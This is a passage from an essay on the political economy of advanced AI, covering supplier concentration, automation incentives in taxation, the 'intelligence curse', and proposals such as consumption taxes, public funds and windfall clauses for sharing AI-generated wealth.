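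Antitrust authorities have mostly investigated AI suppliers so far. The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies in January 2024. That July, American, British and European authorities issued a joint statement about control over chips, data and other inputs. The US Justice Department examined Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps customers use chips more efficiently, but Nvidia completed the deal.

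Korinek and Vipra suggest reviewing partnerships as well as mergers, and setting common technical standards so that customers can switch models easily. They also consider making developers share data, though this could conflict with privacy law. If competition failed anyway, a government could regulate prices, but Athey and Scott Morton warn that a supplier whose usage fee is capped will raise its access fee. A regulator would have to limit both fees, and overly tight limits could discourage investment in better models.

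### Depending on the same few models

A market with few suppliers is easier to regulate for safety. Inspectors at five companies could cover most of the leading closed models, but they couldn't check everyone who runs an open-weight model. Competition lowers prices, but it also makes some safety rules harder to enforce.

A fault at one dominant supplier can affect a whole economy at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. An AI outage could do more lasting damage if firms had dismissed the people who used to do the work.

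Organizations that use the same model are also exposed to the same mistakes. If five employers use unrelated systems that each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten, only one in 100,000 good applicants is wrongly rejected by all five. If all five use the same system and it makes the same mistake each time, one in ten is.

Dependence can also raise prices later. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the monopolist's markup rises from 32 to 50 per cent as workers leave the occupation, because customers can no longer hire people instead. Athey and Scott Morton add that a country may find it expensive to rebuild lost skills, which weakens its bargaining position with foreign suppliers.

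### Who decides whether AI replaces or assists workers

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that a technology's effect on workers depends on choices about what to build. Developers can aim to match people at existing tasks, or to give them better information and new tasks. Acemoglu and Johnson think the leading technology companies focus too much on replacing people, and that their wealth and prestige help them persuade others that this is the natural direction of progress. If a few companies train nearly all the leading models, their preferences have more influence over what gets built.

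More competition among suppliers wouldn't necessarily produce AI that helps workers. Customers decide how to use AI, and the same model can either replace staff or help them. A supplier that offered only tools that assist staff would also lose customers to one that sold cheaper replacements for staff.

Suppliers influence what customers choose through the products they build and how they charge for them. A supplier that charges for each completed task has more reason to build AI that works without people than one that charges for each employee who uses its assistant. If a customer cuts its staff from 100 to 50, the supplier charging per employee loses half its revenue from that customer. The supplier charging per task loses nothing, and may gain if AI takes over the departed employees' work.

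Taxes also affect whether employers choose AI or workers. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate that the United States taxes labour at more than 25 per cent, but software and equipment at about 5 per cent. Suppose a person's work costs an employer $100, including $25 in tax, and AI that does the same work costs $95, including $5 in tax. The employer saves $5 by choosing AI, even though AI costs $15 more before tax. Equal tax rates would remove that incentive, regardless of the number of AI suppliers.

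## Ownership by a few firms and the balance of political power

The owners of AI could afford to compensate the people it displaces. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital 40. AI doubles output to 200, but labour's share falls to 20 per cent, so workers earn 40 and owners earn 160. A tax of 12.5 per cent on the owners' income would raise 20 and bring workers back to 60. Owners would keep 140, three and a half times what they had before.

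Compensating workers would require a higher tax on owners' income if AI added less to output. If output rose only from 100 to 120 and labour's share still fell to 20 per cent, workers would earn 24, and restoring their original 60 would require a tax of 37.5 per cent. Letting workers share fully in the growth would also require a higher tax. If output doubled, keeping their share at 60 per cent would require a tax of 50 per cent, though owners would still have twice as much as before.

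The money would exist in all three cases. But a government would have to pass the tax, and later governments would have to keep it, while owners received most of the country's income.

### Why governments might stop needing their citizens

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments would lose their main reasons to help. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. The argument has four premises:

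1. Governments look after people partly because they need their work, taxes and military service.
2. AI reduces that need.
3. The owners of AI gain political influence as their income grows.
4. Help for everyone else then depends on the goodwill of owners and officials.

Drago and Laine use schools as an example. A government that relies on income tax collects more if its citizens are skilled, so it has a financial reason to educate them. Parents may still want human teachers when AI can do every job, but a government that no longer expects to tax pupils' future wages has less reason to pay for schools.

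The share of government revenue that comes from AI companies is a rough measure of how far this has gone. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country (a group of mostly rich democracies). Oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse is taking hold once governments depend on AI companies for a similar share.

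Governments also need soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, like Amodei, expect automated weapons and surveillance to weaken this check (*Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025). They add that a government could break up a protest before it put pressure on anyone. The paper's title refers to the possibility that people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system seizing power.

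People could lose influence in this way without becoming poorer. In the opening example, the tax restores workers' income to 60, but their share of all income falls from 60 to 30 per cent, so firms have more reason to make what owners want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer meet their basic needs, for example because data centre operators outbid them for land and energy. If workers spend 20 of their 60 on housing and energy and those prices triple, they have nothing left for anything else.

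### Whether the vote is enough

People who lose their wages can still vote, so if most of the electorate lost income to a small group of owners, it could elect a government that taxed those owners. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, as they write in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. High taxes today can discourage people from working hard or starting businesses, but that would matter much less if AI did the work. Voters also tend to find inherited wealth less fair than high pay.

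But the vote itself may have come from people's ability to threaten the rich. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote to prevent revolution. Payments alone wouldn't have been enough, because a payment one year doesn't guarantee another the next. Suppose poor people can credibly threaten a revolution only one year in ten, such as during a deep recession. If the rich pay them 20 in that year and nothing in the others, the poor receive an average of 2 a year. With the vote, they can tax the rich every year.

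People already have the vote, so the commitment to redistribute could outlast the threat of revolt that produced it. But nobody knows how secure the vote would be if a government with an automated army no longer had to fear a revolt. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that redistribution gives a rich elite a motive for a coup, and that very unequal societies are less likely to keep democracy. In the opening example, a higher tax would strengthen that motive, because a coup that abolished the tax would save owners 20 a year at a rate of 12.5 per cent but 80 at a rate of 50 per cent.

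The owners of AI firms may not need a coup to gain political control. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues find in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that democracy doesn't reliably reduce after-tax inequality. In the handbook version of the paper, they say one possible reason is that the rich can capture a democracy, getting their way while elections continue.

Pensioners are the best evidence that voters who don't work can protect their income. They are only a partial precedent, though. Working people pay for most pensions, and they accept the cost partly because they expect a pension themselves. If hardly anyone worked, people who depended on the state would make up most of the electorate, so they would have more votes than pensioners do now. But they would be asking for money from owners who never expected to depend on the state themselves.

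Trammell and Patel suggest that people who aren't needed for production may still be able to do great damage, for example with biological weapons, and that this could give them a say in how a country shares its resources. This is a poor basis for democracy, because a single extremist could make the same threat as a million unemployed people, and governments would respond with more surveillance.

### What oil states show

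Norway is the most important counterexample to the resource curse. It has become one of the world's richest countries while remaining a democracy, and the public fund that invests its oil income holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept the example but point out that Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

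This is encouraging for today's rich democracies, which would also already have their institutions in place when advanced AI arrives. But even Norway gets about 70 per cent of its government revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs people to staff its army, hospitals and offices. Its experience therefore doesn't show what happens when a government hardly needs workers.

Autocracies with similar income from natural resources have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, find that autocrats are more generous when they face a credible threat of revolt.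 Drago and Laine think that AI surveillance and cheap drones would remove this threat, so they expect only democracies to escape the intelligence curse.

These comparisons can't show how much resource income matters by itself. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that two of its examples, Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, differ in too many other ways. Political institutions seem to make a large difference, but oil states provide little evidence of how those institutions would hold up if AI also replaced soldiers and officials.

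### Whether owners would act together

Companies already use their money to influence governments and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to strengthen the feedback between profit and political influence. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit lobbying for rules that let it replace more of them.

Business owners often have conflicting interests. A chip maker wants AI developers to buy more chips, developers want cheaper chips, and supermarkets want customers with money to spend. In the 2026 midterms, people who had made their money in AI funded rival campaigns for and against stricter regulation. A tax on AI developers alone could win support from other businesses, because the payments it funded would help their customers keep buying. A tax on all capital income would be harder to pass, since it would give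 every owner the same reason to object.

Concentrated ownership makes cooperation easier, since five companies can agree on a campaign more easily than five million shareholders can. A few owners could also unite more easily behind a generous policy, but everyone else would then depend on their goodwill.

Government help can create a similar dependence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people live on state payments instead of wages, the state gains economic power over them and they lose economic power over the state. A government could threaten to cut payments to a region that voted against it. Equal payments guaranteed by a constitution would be harder to abuse, as long as courts and officials enforced the guarantee.

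*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted AI progress while people lose power. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes, unrest or the election of a hostile government long before employers and armies stopped needing people. The votes against data centres came while unemployment was still low. Disempowerment would be most likely if each group lost its influence too gradually, or included too few people, to provoke a response.

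### Inequality when capital replaces labour

If inequality grew over time, redistribution would have to grow with it. In *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to rise from generation to generation because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this argument is wrong about the past but would hold in a fully automated economy.

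Until now, capital has needed workers. Somebody with two hands gains little from a third hammer. So as owners accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less, while wages rose because workers had more to work with. If robots can do all the work, additional robots remain useful without more people, and differences in saving can compound without limit. Suppose two families start with $1 million each. One earns 10 per cent a year and reinvests four fifths of it, while the other earns 7 per cent and reinvests half. After 50 years, the first family has $47 million and the second has $5.6 million.

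Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75, above the highest on record for any country (0.63, for South Africa in 2014). Trammell and Patel expect it to rise further, because about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is in real estate, mostly ordinary homes, which can't be used to build or run robots.

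All of this depends on AI and robots replacing nearly all labour. Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share could rise if some important work still needed people. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that such debates often rest on unstated assumptions. One is that people will still own and control the AI.

Competition would help only while people still had wages. Suppose that in the opening example 60 of the owners' 160 comes from high prices that competition would remove. Without those profits, prices would fall by 30 per cent, and the workers' 40 would buy what 57 bought before. Competition would then help them almost as much as the tax would. But a person with no income would gain nothing from lower prices, and the owners would still receive the other 100, the ordinary return on their capital.

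Foreign ownership makes redistribution harder. If foreigners received half of the 160 and the country couldn't tax them, it would have to tax the other 80 at 25 per cent instead of 12.5 to raise the same revenue. Poor countries would be in the worst position. They have been catching up with rich ones largely by importing machines and know-how that made their workers more productive, and Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once machines can run without workers.

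Owners can also move their investments to avoid tax. Suppose an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a return of 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax country after around a decade. At a return of 100 per cent, this would take less than a year. Investors today also need skilled workers nearby, but a robot factory could go almost anywhere.

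Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to agree on a progressive global tax on capital. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes that such a tax is the only way to prevent extreme inequality, and argues that the debate conflates the question of who bears the tax with other questions. At present, a tax on capital can reduce investment and so lower wages, leaving workers to bear part of it. If people no longer earned wages, owners would bear more of the tax, but lower investment would still slow growth.

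### How widely people hold AI shares

Workers wouldn't need a tax if they owned enough of the capital. With 12.5 per cent of it, they would receive the missing 20 as dividends. But 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for ownership of listed shares at well over 0.9. It would be 0.9 if a tenth of the population owned all the shares in equal amounts.

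Ownership of private companies is more concentrated still, because ordinary savers usually can't buy their shares. Private firms held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000, and their share has since risen to 19 per cent. If an AI company's value grows a hundredfold before it goes public, its founders, early employees and first investors receive nearly all of the gain.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation held about 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. Later share sales will have changed these figures. Microsoft's own shareholders include pension savers, so some of OpenAI's profits would indirectly reach many people. The foundation is meant to use its share for charitable purposes, but the public doesn't choose its board.

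Income from shares can also be spread much more widely than control. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but has about three fifths of the votes, because his shares carry extra voting rights. Giving every citizen some ordinary Meta shares would spread the dividends without giving the public any control over how the company uses AI.

### Taxes on spending, capital and windfalls

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood work out which taxes would still raise money as labour income shrank. They recommend relying first on taxes on consumption. A 25 per cent tax on spending takes as much from a worker as a 20 per cent tax on her wages, since under either one $100 of wages buys $80 worth of goods. People who live on existing wealth also pay the spending tax. It doesn't discourage saving if the rate stays the same over time. If the government pays the revenue out equally,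 poorer people receive more than they pay.

A consumption tax misses profits that owners reinvest. An owner who earns $1 billion and spends $10 million pays tax only on the $10 million. If AI companies kept putting most of their income into more AI, a growing part of the economy would escape the tax. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI capital itself. In a simple version of their model, the best rate is around 4 per cent, which reflects how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later. A higher rate would pay people more at first but leave less capital to tax in future.

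A windfall tax falls only on what economists call rents, the profits above what investors needed to make the investment worthwhile. In principle, the tax can be very high without discouraging investment. If 60 of the owners' 160 were rents, a one-third tax on those rents would raise the 20 that workers need.

Rents are hard to identify in a risky industry. Suppose ten developers each invest $10 billion. Nine fail, and the tenth gets back $150 billion, so together they gain $50 billion. If the government takes half of the winner's $140 billion profit and gives the losers nothing, investors get back only $80 billion of their $100 billion, and they won't invest next time. If it also refunds half of each loser's loss, investors get back $125 billion. Korinek and Lockwood note that treating gains and losses equally is difficult in practice.

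Timing also complicates capital taxation. Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, explains that in theory the ideal tax on capital is zero before people decide how much to save, but 100 per cent afterwards, because it can no longer affect that decision. A government that surprised investors with such a tax would struggle to convince them that it wouldn't do so again.

Politicians and AI executives have proposed narrower taxes. In 2025 Amodei suggested that AI companies might give the government 3 per cent of the revenue from their models. On revenue of $100 billion, that would raise $3 billion, or about $9 per American, so the tax would raise a significant amount only if the industry became many times larger. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a robot tax on large companies the same year. Korinek and Lockwood advise against relying on robot taxes while people are still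 the main consumers, because these taxes discourage useful investment. They prefer to tax what households spend on AI and robot services.

### Public funds, stakes and promises

A government can also collect its share as an owner, through a public fund. The fund earns little if AI falls short of expectations, but if AI comes to dominate the economy, the fund's income rises as wages fall. Korinek and Lockwood see this automatic adjustment as a major advantage because nobody knows how far or how fast AI will advance.

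Norway's oil fund would be difficult to copy at a larger scale. A US fund with $300,000 for each of about 340 million people would need roughly $100 trillion, more than three times the country's annual output. Norway could also tax its oil heavily because companies can't move an oilfield, whereas AI companies can build their next data centre abroad.

A government could take shares from companies instead of buying them. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman proposed that large companies pay 2.5 per cent of their value each year, in shares if they chose, into a fund for all American adults. The US government set some precedent for public stakes when it took about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel in August 2025. But a government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it enforces competition or safety rules against that company. Officials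 could also spend the fund early or use its shareholder votes to reward allies.

Universal basic capital gives shares to individuals, which makes it harder for a later government to take the shares back. A 2025 US law does this on a small scale by investing $1,000 in an American share fund for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 7 per cent after inflation, the money would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, far too little to replace a wage. Larger grants would need limits on selling, because people in financial trouble might have to sell just before their shares became valuable.

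Under the Windfall Clause, which researchers at Oxford and elsewhere proposed in 2020, an AI developer voluntarily promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. For example, it might promise half of any annual profit above 1 per cent of world output. That threshold would now be over $1 trillion, more than any company has ever earned in a year, so the promise costs almost nothing today. Companies might sign for that reason, but they would have the most to gain from breaking the promise if it ever applied.

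OpenAI's history shows how weak such a promise can be. The company capped its investors' returns so that profits above the cap would go to its non-profit parent. In April 2025, Drago and Laine criticised its plan to remove the cap, and a restructuring that October replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. A binding contract with outside beneficiaries who could sue would be stronger than a rule that a company can renegotiate with its investors.

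Drago and Laine put more hope in keeping people economically useful, by developing AI that assists workers and giving individuals control over their own AI systems. Trammell and Patel consider it hopeless to preserve labour's importance permanently in this way, and would redistribute capital instead. The two approaches could work in sequence, since AI that assists workers might preserve their bargaining power long enough for them to win a share of the capital.

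### Why owners have reason to oppose delay

In the opening example, AI raises the owners' income by 120 a year and lowers the workers' by 20, so each year of delay costs owners six times as much as it saves workers. The 12.5 per cent tax would cost owners 20 a year. If workers could block AI until owners agreed to pay, owners would do better to accept the tax and keep the other 100 a year. Workers could use the threat of delay to bargain for compensation, as the dockworkers did when they won royalties on containers.

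Concentrated ownership makes that bargain harder to win. Suppose a rule that slows automation for a year costs AI owners $20 billion and saves a million workers $20,000 each, so both sides have the same total at stake. If four companies own the AI equally, each loses $5 billion and can pay for a lobbying campaign by itself, while the workers have to organise a million people. If 100 million shareholders owned it equally, each would lose $200, and few would bother to campaign. Professional licences often last because a small group of workers has much more at stake than each customer, but in the four-company case the small group is the owners, who would oppose the rule.

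Some owners want delay. An established developer may welcome safety rules that smaller competitors can't afford to meet, and the owners of existing data centres can charge more if towns refuse new ones. Others, including some who funded the campaign for stricter regulation, fear the technology itself. But Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit prevents, the more companies gain by getting round it. Countries that accept strict limits alone may also fall behind.

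Even a temporary delay could leave enough time to build a lasting offset. If every company handed over 2.5 per cent of its shares each year, as Altman proposed for large companies, a public fund would own 12.5 per cent of them after a little over five years. If those companies earned all of the capital income and paid it out, the fund could then pay workers the missing 20 without further tax. A six-year delay would be long enough to put the full offset in place before workers needed it, but only if the share transfers began at the start of the delay, while employers and governments still depended on their work.
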